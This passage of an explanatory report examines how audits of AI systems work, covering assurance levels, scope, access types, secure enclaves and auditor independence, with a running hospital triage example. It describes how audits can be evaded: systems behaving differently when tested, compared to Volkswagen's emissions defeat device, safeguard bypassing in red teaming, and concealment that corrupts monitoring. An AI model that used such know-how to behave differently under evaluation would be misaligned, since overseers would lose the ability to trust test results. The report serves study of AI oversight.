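# Audits of AI systems: what they can establish about performance, reliability and safety

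## What an audit is and how it differs from other checks

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence that ends in a stated conclusion about whether a claim is true or whether something meets a standard. Accountants audit company accounts, certification bodies audit factories, and tax authorities audit returns. An AI audit applies the same procedure to software that makes predictions, sorts documents or generates text, or to the company behind it. Buyers, regulators, investors and insurers want such audits because they have to rely on what AI companies tell them and can rarely check it themselves.

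### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies a set of criteria. An audit therefore has five parts: a subject, criteria, evidence, a conclusion, and an auditor who did not make the subject.

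Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to sort referral letters from family doctors. The system marks each letter urgent or routine, and staff book the urgent patients first. The maker says the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters, so if 1,000 urgent letters arrive in a year, at most nine should be marked routine.

The subject of this audit is the sorting system, and the criterion is the maker's 1% figure. The evidence might be a sample of letters that clinicians have graded themselves, together with the system's logs and the maker's test records. ISO distinguishes findings from the conclusion. A finding is the result of comparing one piece of evidence with the criteria, for example that the system put four urgent letters from the March sample in the routine pile. The conclusion is what the auditor decides after weighing all the findings. Most audits rely on samples because time and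 money are limited, and ISO says the confidence a conclusion deserves depends on how well the auditor sampled.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for accountants, including ISAE 3000, which covers work on anything other than past financial results. Under the framework published with it in the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The maker's 1% is relevant, but it is not complete, since a system that marked every letter urgent would miss none and would be useless to the hospital. A reliable criterion is one that different auditors would measure in much the same way. The 1% may not be reliable, because two clinicians can disagree about whether a letter is urgent, and two auditors would then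 count different misses.

Unlike an evaluation, which is any measurement of what a model or system does, an audit must reach a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the leading AI companies, distinguishes evaluation from verification, the act of confirming that one specific claim is true. It treats an audit as a more demanding exercise that can draw on both. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also emphasizes the conclusion, requiring an outside audit to reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it.

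Accountants also offer "agreed-upon procedures" engagements, which resemble audits but don't provide a conclusion. The client and the accountant agree in advance which checks to run, and the accountant reports the findings. In an assurance engagement, such as an audit, the accountant decides which checks are necessary, adds more if something unexpected appears, and gives a conclusion. Much outside testing of AI models is closer to agreed-upon procedures, whatever it is called. A hospital that receives only a table of test scores must still make its own judgment about the 1%.

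Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the maker measures the miss rate and the auditor examines whether that measurement is sound, while in a direct engagement the auditor measures it. Attestation is usually cheaper, but the auditor starts from the maker's letters and the maker's definition of urgent.

### First, second and third parties

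ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself, as when the maker's own quality team, or someone acting for the maker, checks the sorting system. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a body with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, so an audit by the hospital's own analysts or a consultant it hired would count. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent organisation, such as a certification body or a regulator.

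Writers on algorithms often define these parties differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on the European Union's AI rules, treats any contractor of the developer as a second party, including the large accounting firms, and only an organisation with no contract with the developer as a third party. A certification body that the maker pays is therefore a second party under this definition but a third party under ISO's. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition than either, in which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

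In the most practical sense, a third-party audit is one done by an assessor who neither made the system nor is buying it. A hospital that sees "third-party audit" on a report's cover page still does not know who chose the auditor or who paid, and both can affect the auditor's independence.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system or company is true, and the work that produces that confidence. ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the auditor accepts that a clean conclusion will be given on a materially wrong claim. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may be higher, but the work must still raise the reader's confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

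The wording of an auditor's conclusion shows the level of assurance. A reasonable-assurance conclusion is positive, as in the IAASB's model sentence, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". In a limited-assurance conclusion, the auditor uses a double negative, stating that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest non-compliance. For the hospital, a reasonable-assurance conclusion would be an opinion that the system misses fewer than 1% of urgent letters. A limited-assurance conclusion would mean only that the auditor checked less thoroughly and found no reason to think the claim wrong.

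Limited assurance can involve much less work than reasonable assurance. The auditor relies more on questioning the auditee's staff and looking for odd patterns in the figures, does less testing of internal controls, if any, and gathers less evidence from outside the company. The auditor may also examine fewer items, use quarterly figures where reasonable assurance would call for monthly ones, and resolve an anomaly by asking someone to explain it.

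In the hospital's case, for limited assurance the auditor could interview the maker's testers, read their test report and compare the miss rate from one quarter to the next. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would more likely sample the letters, get clinicians to grade them without seeing the system's answer, and check that the logs record what the system did.

The IAASB does not put a number on either reasonable or limited assurance. It describes limited assurance as ranging from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so a reader learns little from the label alone. For that reason, a limited-assurance report must summarise the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been. Under the framework, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for a reasonable-assurance conclusion may not switch to a limited-assurance one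 for that reason.

Reasonable assurance is a "high but not an absolute level of assurance", according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), which covers a related standard for sustainability reports. It cannot be absolute because auditors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. These two levels of assurance were not designed for AI, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI companies.

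### Other ways of checking the same system

An audit is one of several checks the hospital could ask for, and salespeople do not always distinguish between them. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a score. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes adversarial testing as structured attempts to get around a model's safeguards with techniques a malicious actor might use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

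The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes several other checks. In certification, an independent body attests that a product or service has met objective standards. An impact assessment is used to anticipate a system's effects on matters such as equality, human rights or data protection. Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a system satisfies a requirement.

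| Method | Question it answers for the hospital | Who usually does it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Is the claim of fewer than 1% missed letters true, at a stated level of assurance? | An outside auditor, or an internal team separate from the developers | Anything beyond the scope and the period that the auditor examined |
| Benchmark | How many urgent letters does the system miss in a fixed test set? | The maker or academic researchers | Whether the test letters resemble this hospital's letters |
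| Red teaming | Can a strangely worded or malicious letter fool the system? | Specialist testers, on the maker's staff or hired | How often such failures happen in ordinary use, and any attack the testers did not think of |
| Safety case | Why should anyone believe the system is safe enough to sort these letters? | The maker or the hospital writes it; a reviewer challenges it | Whether the evidence is sound, until someone independent checks it |
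| Certification | Does the product, or the maker's way of working, meet a published standard? | A certification body | The miss rate, if the standard does not cover it |
| Impact assessment | Which patients could the system harm, and how? | The hospital or the maker, usually before launch | Whether those harms occur, and how often |
| Continuous monitoring | Has the system's behaviour changed since last month? | The hospital and the maker | Misses that nobody discovers, because no one rereads the routine pile |
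| Incident investigation | Why did this patient's letter end up in the routine pile? | The hospital, the maker or a safety regulator | How common the fault is among letters that led to no complaint |
| Formal verification | Does the software always put every incoming letter in one pile or the other? | Specialist engineers | Whether it is the right pile, since "urgent" has no mathematical definition |

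Most of these checks can provide evidence for an audit, but an auditor who relies on just one will miss the problems it can't detect. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways of confirming a developer's own tests. Replication means running the tests again, which can expose errors in the original set-up or results that change substantially with small changes in wording. A methodology review examines whether the tests measure the right thing, without running anything. For the hospital, replication would catch a mistake in the scoring script, while a review would notice that every test letter came from a single region. Neither would be likely to catch the other's problem. The Forum represents the companies that such assessors would examine, and it presents outside assessment as something developers use when they find it helpful, but this does not affect the technical point.

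Certification is probably the check that misleads buyers most often. Many certificates cover a company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run itself. Such a certificate can be genuine and still contain nothing about how many letters the product misses.

### The dispute over the word

In accounting, the IAASB's framework warns practitioners against inappropriate use of the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" in a report on any other kind of work. The word "audit" has spread in AI without a similar restriction. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on auditing how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, and found large gaps between those audits and what other industries expect of an audit.

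The word "audit" covers both outsiders' tests of finished products and employees' reviews of how their own company builds them, partly because of how the practice developed. Early audits of algorithms came from journalists and academics who tested products already on the market. One found large differences in the error rates of facial-analysis systems between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), nearly all of them at Google, proposed that companies also audit their own products. A dedicated team of employees would follow a product through its development and could advise dropping it before launch. They argued that outsiders usually saw only a system's outputs, and only after it had caused harm, whereas employees could inspect training data and unfinished models. The drawback was that the findings went mainly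 to the company itself.

Kim and colleagues propose reserving "audit" for checks of a system's outcomes, done mostly after deployment and to find fault. They call the wider work "assurance", which also examines the process behind the outcomes, runs throughout development and aims at improvement. They treat audits as a large part of assurance, and acknowledge that others, including Raji and colleagues, use "audit" for the whole. Brundage and colleagues also use "audit" in this wider sense. The audits they describe cover a company's governance and computing hardware as well as its models, continue as the systems change, and give the company a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes.

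Kim and colleagues take their distinction from business accounting, which supports it only weakly. In the IAASB's scheme, an audit of accounts is one type of assurance engagement, distinguished by its subject, past financial information. ISAE 3000 covers statements about both processes and results, while ISO's guidance on auditing is almost wholly about processes.

Their distinction does reflect a real difference in how assessors relate to developers, though. An assessor who works alongside the developers can get a fault fixed while it is still easy to fix, but may later have to judge a system built on the assessor's own advice. The accountants' ethics code calls this self-review and lists it as a threat to objectivity.

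The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* uses "assurance" as the umbrella term and treats audits as one form of it. This is the most convenient arrangement, as long as "audit" can cover processes too. A piece of work is then an audit if it reaches a conclusion against criteria, which a hospital can look for in the report. An "assurance report" that makes recommendations but reaches no conclusion on the maker's 1% claim is not an audit of that claim.

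### Performance, reliability and safety

Performance is how well a system does its task on a given set of cases. For the hospital, that is the miss rate and the number of routine letters the system wrongly marks urgent. Reliability is whether that performance holds up from one run to the next on the same letter, from one clinic to another, on poor scans and unusual phrasing, and over the months. Brundage and colleagues define safety as functioning in a way that avoids significant harm, whether from accident or misuse.

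A system can do well on one of performance, reliability and safety and badly on another. Raji and colleagues give the example of a power plant that reliably produces electricity but harms its surroundings by polluting them. Similarly, suppose the sorting system misses 0.5% of urgent letters month after month, well within the maker's claim. Patients may still come to serious harm if most of the missed letters concern suspected cancers, or if staff trust the system so much that they no longer check the routine pile. Conversely, a system that misses 3% fails the maker's claim but might still be safe enough in a hospital where a nurse reads every routine letter the same day.

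Each property needs its own evidence, so an audit can be strong on one and weak on another. A well-drawn sample of graded letters can establish the miss rate. Testing reliability takes repeated runs over a longer period, including the weeks after the maker changes something. To assess safety, the auditor has to watch what staff do with the software's answers, find out what happens to a patient whose letter waits, and ask who would notice. An auditor with 2,000 graded letters and no access to the booking office could reach a firm conclusion about the 1% figure but would have very little basis for one about harm.

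## Setting the scope, the standard and the depth

Before the auditor gathers evidence, the client and the auditor have to agree on what the audit will cover, what standard the auditor will apply, and how deeply the auditor will look. A poor choice on any of these can make the audit's conclusion misleading even if every finding is correct.

### Model, system or company

The hospital's software is built around a model, the trained part that scores the text of a letter for urgency. The system is the model plus what the maker has put around it, such as the program that reads scanned letters, the cut-off score above which a letter counts as urgent, and the screen that booking staff use. The maker itself lies beyond the system, with its other products, release procedures and servers.

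Most checks cover only the model. Rismani and colleagues (2025), cited by Davis and colleagues, found that over 57% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. Brundage and colleagues argue that checking only the model can lead to abstraction errors, which are wrong conclusions about the whole system drawn from sound findings about one part. They describe four kinds with leading AI companies in mind, and each has a counterpart at the hospital.

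Portfolio blindness happens when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers assume the result applies to the developer's other systems. A leading AI company keeps many versions of its models at once, including research models, preview builds for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The sorting software's maker might give the auditor its current release while two of the hospital's clinics still run an older one.

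A model can also stay the same while the prompts, filters, tools and routing around it change. This is called configuration drift, and it can change what the system does. For example, if staff complain about false alarms, the maker might raise the cut-off score from 0.5 to 0.6. The model is identical to the one the auditor tested, but the system now sends more urgent letters to the routine pile. The audited and deployed systems can also differ from the first day, if the auditor tested a demonstration copy with settings that no clinic uses.

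Components that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system. A chatbot model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still help cause harm once a program lets it chain together dozens of actions. In the hospital, the scanning program might pass its own test by reading 99% of words correctly, and the model might pass its own by sorting clean text almost perfectly. But if the scanning program tends to lose the last line of a crooked page, and family doctors tend to write "suspected cancer" on that line, the combined system will tend to miss suspected cancers. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model itself is worrying.

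The fourth kind concerns security. A company may protect its public service with log-ins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but store its model's weights carelessly. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without those protections. An audit of the public service alone would give a favourable picture of the company even though its most valuable asset was easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

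They propose treating the whole company as the main unit of analysis and examining its models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. They include hardware because computing power that a company can't account for may point to a training run or an internal product that the auditor wasn't told about.

Widening an audit's scope adds uncertainty as well as expense. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several interacting AI agents adds sources of variance, and that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest case well. A narrow audit can therefore give a firmer answer than a wide one, but to a smaller question than the one people care about.

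For the hospital's 1% claim, the sensible scope is the installed system in its own clinics, and the maker's board minutes can be left for later. The scope is harder to set if the maker built the software on another company's general-purpose model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That seems too strong for a miss rate, which auditors can measure from a sample of graded letters without examining the underlying model. It is more persuasive for claims about security, or about what happens when the supplier replaces the model.

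### What published system audits look like

The aviation industry has examined how parts work together since the 1960s, through what Davis and colleagues call system integration audits. Davis and colleagues open with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated and installed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

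The review adopts three conditions for an audit, drawn from aerospace practice. The auditor must be independent and external. The process must be systematic and traceable, and must follow a standard or certification framework. The evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so a claim about a system requires tests of that system.

To compare AI audits, Davis and colleagues searched six academic databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. They removed duplicates and retracted papers, and reviewers then screened titles and abstracts for audits that covered how AI systems connect to other components, to their surroundings or to one another. Fifty-eight documents remained.

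These 58 documents met the condition on system-level evidence largely because the reviewers had selected them for it, but they mostly failed the other two. More than half specify no auditor role, nearly three-quarters take an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. The review does not count how many documents meet all three conditions, but it can be no more than two, since three would be over 5% of the 58.

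That figure is less damning than it looks, because about two-thirds of the documents propose a way of auditing rather than report an audit. The databases also favour academic work, so they would miss most of what commercial auditors do under confidentiality agreements. The review does establish that the research literature doesn't offer buyers a tested method for auditing a whole AI system.

Even papers that set out to examine systems sometimes evaluated only the models. Davis and colleagues cite a study described as an audit of systems for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, which reported figures such as sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) for the models alone. The hospital would make the same mistake if it accepted a miss rate measured on cleanly typed text as the miss rate for crooked scans.

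The review also found three qualities that matter specifically when parts are joined together, each in roughly a tenth of the documents or fewer. Compatibility is whether the connected parts work together, such as whether the scanning program passes on text in the format the model needs. Completeness is whether anything is missing, including places where people use the system but nobody has tested it. Oversight is who has the authority to overrule the system. An auditor could turn all three into questions for the hospital in an afternoon.

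### Turning "safe" into a claim that can be tested

No test could show that the statement "the system is safe" is false, because it does not specify what would count against it. A testable claim needs a population, a measure, a threshold and conditions. The hospital's version might read:

"Family doctors sent letters to the hospital's six clinics from January to March, and a panel of clinicians graded some of them urgent. Version 4.1 of the system, using the clinics' cut-off score, put fewer than 1% of those urgent letters in the routine pile."

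The population here is the urgent letters from one quarter. This wording requires deciding whether to include difficult cases, such as handwritten letters and scans the software rejects as unreadable. A maker that leaves them out may meet the 1% figure even though the rate for the hospital's patients is much worse.

The measure is the share of urgent letters that the system misses, and dividing by all letters instead can reverse the result. Suppose 10,000 letters arrive in a year, 1,000 of them urgent, and the system puts 80 of the urgent ones in the routine pile. Those 80 are 8% of urgent letters but only 0.8% of all letters. A brochure's claim of "fewer than 1% missed" would therefore be true as a share of all letters, even though the system misses urgent letters at eight times that rate.

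The maker chose the 1% threshold, and the hospital should ask whether it is the right one. If the clerks who used to sort the letters missed 3%, a system that misses 1.5% is an improvement even though it falls short of the maker's claim. If a nurse used to sort them and caught nearly everything, a system that misses 1% may be worse. The hospital should set its threshold before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that the system meets.

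The conditions are the version, the cut-off score and the clinics. They limit the conclusion to the circumstances the auditor examined and make it possible to notice later if those circumstances have changed.

So far the claim is only about performance. To address safety, the hospital needs claims about what happens to patients, for example that a clinician reads every letter in the routine pile within two working days, or that no patient with suspected cancer waits more than two weeks for an appointment because of the sorting. An auditor can test both against booking records. Calling the system safe then means making a set of such claims and arguing that together they cover the ways patients could come to harm. A safety case provides that argument.

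Claims about the most advanced AI are harder to make precise. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for a short audit, in which a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The conclusion includes its conditions, but "reliably" and "novel" are not defined by any measure, so two auditors could read the same test records and disagree. A better sample of theirs is that the company's computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The auditor and the company have to settle that size in advance, which leaves little to dispute afterward.

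### What a management-system certificate covers

The certificate an AI company is most likely to show a buyer is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system. The company must have a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, monitor its own performance, run internal audits and correct what goes wrong.

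ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum miss rate for referral letters or anything else. The maker of the sorting software could measure a miss rate of 8%, record it, assess the risk, accept it with proper sign-off, and keep its certificate, while an uncertified two-person firm might have a product that misses 0.2%.

The certificate provides some indirect evidence about accuracy, because a company that logs errors and reviews them every month is more likely to notice a rising miss rate than one that doesn't. The hospital can check that the certificate's scope includes the team that builds the sorting software, then ask for the test records the team should have.

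### The company's claims or an outside standard

An auditor can check whether a company's statements are true or whether its practices meet a standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading AI companies to do both, judging practices against the companies' own safety policies, the law and industry best practice.

Checking a company's claims is quicker and can catch exaggeration, but the company decides what to claim. A maker that promises only that its software "supports clinical staff" gives the auditor nothing to refute, and a company with an unambitious safety policy can easily comply with it.

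Outside standards only partly fill that gap. Brundage and colleagues examined how well leading developers' safety policies and recent rules cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Company policies fully covered only information security. New laws in California and New York also covered security fully, but they covered misuse and unintended behaviour partly and social effects not at all. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did best, covering social effects partly and the other three risks fully. An auditor who used company policy as the only standard could give a clean conclusion on an area the policy barely covers.

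In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reported that such evaluators have no uniform set of rules. For now, much of the standard therefore depends on what each company and its auditor agree. Readers of the resulting report should check who wrote the criteria and whether the auditor was free to add to them.

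### Four levels of depth

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for leading AI companies, taking as their starting point the two levels accountants use, limited and reasonable assurance. The AALs differ in how long the audit lasts, what the auditor sees, and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
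|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box, internal safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box, any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
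| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records, physical inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team runs its own tests on one system, tries to bypass its safeguards, reads some documents and interviews a few key staff. This can uncover dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so a gap between the paperwork and what staff do would probably go unnoticed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at this level. They concede that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields.

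At AAL-2, the auditor checks the company's claims instead of relying mainly on its word. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, examines the system with its safeguards removed, reads records of release decisions and interviews staff in several departments. It also develops statistical signatures to check that the model it tested is the one customers get. An audit at this level can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but it assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is lying.

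AAL-3 relies much less on that assumption. The auditor may look at anything, follows major decisions as the company makes them, monitors the systems automatically, and tracks the use of computing power so that a large secret training run would stand out. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose most concealment, but not schemes that corrupt the monitoring equipment or involve collusion among several parties.

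At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company, or a government behind it, is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced visits, verify which software the chips are running, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. The teams could still miss an entirely new evasion technique or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

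The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most to a reader, because below AAL-3 a clean conclusion depends on the company being honest. Brundage and colleagues would make AAL-1 the minimum for every frontier AI developer, and want the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon. Even audits at AAL-2 would not rule out determined deception.

The scale is a proposal, and its lists of what each level can detect are based on reasoning and comparisons with other industries, because nobody had carried out an audit at the upper levels when the paper appeared. The paper describes its cost estimates as highly uncertain. Several contributors work for organisations that could sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The most useful part for a buyer is the practice of writing down, next to each conclusion, what the auditor took on trust.

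### How the forecasts look at the end of 2026

The forecast for AAL-2 depended on the industry investing in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. That condition was still unmet in May 2026, towards the end of the forecast period. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no widely accepted framework that sets out which kinds of evaluation need which kinds of access, and with what security risks. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute in London, drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, governments and elsewhere. Google's support for the project gives the paper some reason to dwell on the risks of letting outsiders in, but evaluators also complain about the missing standards.

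Reports from the autumn support this view. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Krywko (2026) concluded in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Miles Brundage, the AAL paper's lead author, also runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes this kind of auditing. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes plans for pilot audits meant to take the practice "from 0 to 1".

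A company could still give one trusted auditor AAL-2 access under a private contract, without an industry standard. But AAL-2 did not become a service that an ordinary company could order and an outsider could recognise by the forecast date. AAL-3 was forecast for early 2027, now weeks away, provided that large investments started soon after January 2026. That date looks much too early. AAL-4 depends partly on secure hardware that evaluators have tried only on a small scale.

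### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How deep an audit can go depends on what the company lets the auditor see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three broad types.

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. For the hospital's software, the auditor feeds in letters and notes which pile each one goes into. The auditor may also get versions of a model from different points in its training, or a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

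Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's internals. The hospital's auditor might see the urgency score behind each decision. Without the scores, the auditor couldn't tell a routine letter that was nearly marked urgent, with a score of 0.49, from one that scored 0.02. In a language model, the equivalent is the probability it gives to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues also count some kinds of further training of the model as grey-box access.

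With white-box access, an auditor can see and change a model's activations (the values inside the network as it processes an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change in any internal number would alter the result). This makes it easier to bring out dangerous abilities that questions alone would miss.

Reports use these labels inconsistently, so a buyer should not rely on them. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind those next-word probabilities, in the black-box access for AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class logits as grey-box. Hurel and colleagues borrow their levels from Charnock and colleagues, but move a model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, from black-box to grey-box. The names are also easy to confuse, since Charnock and colleagues call their levels AL1 to AL3. An audit contract should list the items the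 auditor will receive, and the audit report should list what was actually provided.

Whatever type of access auditors have, they are also limited by what they know about the model, such as what the company trained it on, which safeguards surround it and how the company's own tests went. For example, an auditor who does not know that a system has been instructed to avoid a subject can easily conclude, wrongly, that it lacks knowledge of that subject.

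Time also limits the depth of an audit. Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week at most with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer evaluation takes more of the company's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much over four weeks that the tested version is no longer the one customers get.

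Deeper access also creates more ways for secrets to escape. From next-word probabilities alone, researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's internal size. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen log-in details
- access that continues after the work has ended

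Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that most of the risk can be handled with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened what, and supervised reading rooms.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Auditors also have information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy" problem, in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. The auditor needs to know about the model, and the company needs assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch what the auditor types, but this would reveal the test questions, and the company could then train its model on them.

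A company that knows how a test works can design its product to behave differently during the test. Volkswagen did this with software in some of its cars that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running, and switched the emission controls to suit. Bucknall and colleagues point out that AI developers would not need to detect a test, because they usually know when one is taking place and control the system throughout.

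Auditors usually reach a model over the internet through the company's own interface, which protects the company far better than the auditor. Some companies offer not to keep records of what customers send, but an auditor has no clear way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on "semi-private" puzzles and kept their fully private ones off the company's servers.

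Auditing on the company's premises gives the company the most control over its model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer this option in principle, but they expect governments to resist inspections by foreigners while AI has no international body like the one for nuclear energy. Voluntary visits are possible now. They could follow the practice in mergers, where companies negotiating a purchase often let a separate "clean team" read confidential papers that the buyer's managers can't see. An embedded evaluator goes further, working inside the company with some of the access its staff have. In all these arrangements, the company can still see the auditor's questions because they run on its machines.

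A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer chip in which a program can run without the machine's owner being able to look inside. Enclaves are meant to protect both the company and the auditor. The company puts in its model, the auditor puts in the test, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on NVIDIA H100 chips, although Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks, let the evaluator see the model's architecture, and required every party to be online at the same time. The trials suggest that enclaves can work for fixed tests on a small model, but they don't show that an auditor could use one for open-ended probing of a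 leading model.

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising technical option, but did not know whether they would work for models with billions of parameters. They thought homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, was far from ready for modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement about a model is true without revealing the model, have not yet been shown to work at that scale either, and Bucknall and colleagues add that existing proposals for using them in audits let the company see the whole audit.

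They also raise a simpler solution, a neutral go-between that sees everything and passes on only what each side is entitled to know. This requires no new technology, but the company would have to give up some control to an organisation that both sides trust.

There is a reasonable case for auditors to be less secretive. After an early outside evaluation by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give most of this help in advance by providing better access and information, and that independence is worth some rediscovery of what the company already knows. The company can also explain its model in detail without seeing any test questions.

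The hospital can avoid most of these difficulties. If the software runs on the hospital's computers, the auditor can disconnect it from the maker and test it on letters that arrived after the maker finished version 4.1, so they can't have been in its training data. If it runs on the maker's servers, the maker may be able to keep every letter the auditor sends, so the auditor should use those letters for only one test.

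## Choosing the auditor and deciding who pays

Suppose the maker of the sorting software offers to hire an auditor, pay for the audit and send the hospital the report. Such offers are common. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues observe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in markets from company accounts to food safety and carbon offsets, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report.

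An auditor in that position can please the client without fabricating results. Checking the 1% claim involves many small judgments, such as whether a smudged letter counts as unreadable or which of two clinicians is right about a borderline case. An auditor who settles each doubtful case in the maker's favour can turn a miss rate of 1.3% into 0.9%.

### How an auditor comes to depend on the company

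Fees are the most visible tie between an auditor and the company it audits. The company can make payment conditional on a good report. A fee that is too low also weakens the audit, because an underpaid auditor grades fewer letters, accepts the maker's logs and asks fewer questions, which makes faults harder to find.

An auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. A reputation for leniency also attracts other companies that want an easy report.

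Equity and bonuses tie an auditor's wealth to the company's. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that some assessors will come from AI companies, whose former staff usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. An assessor who still holds those shares loses money if a harsh report lowers the company's value.

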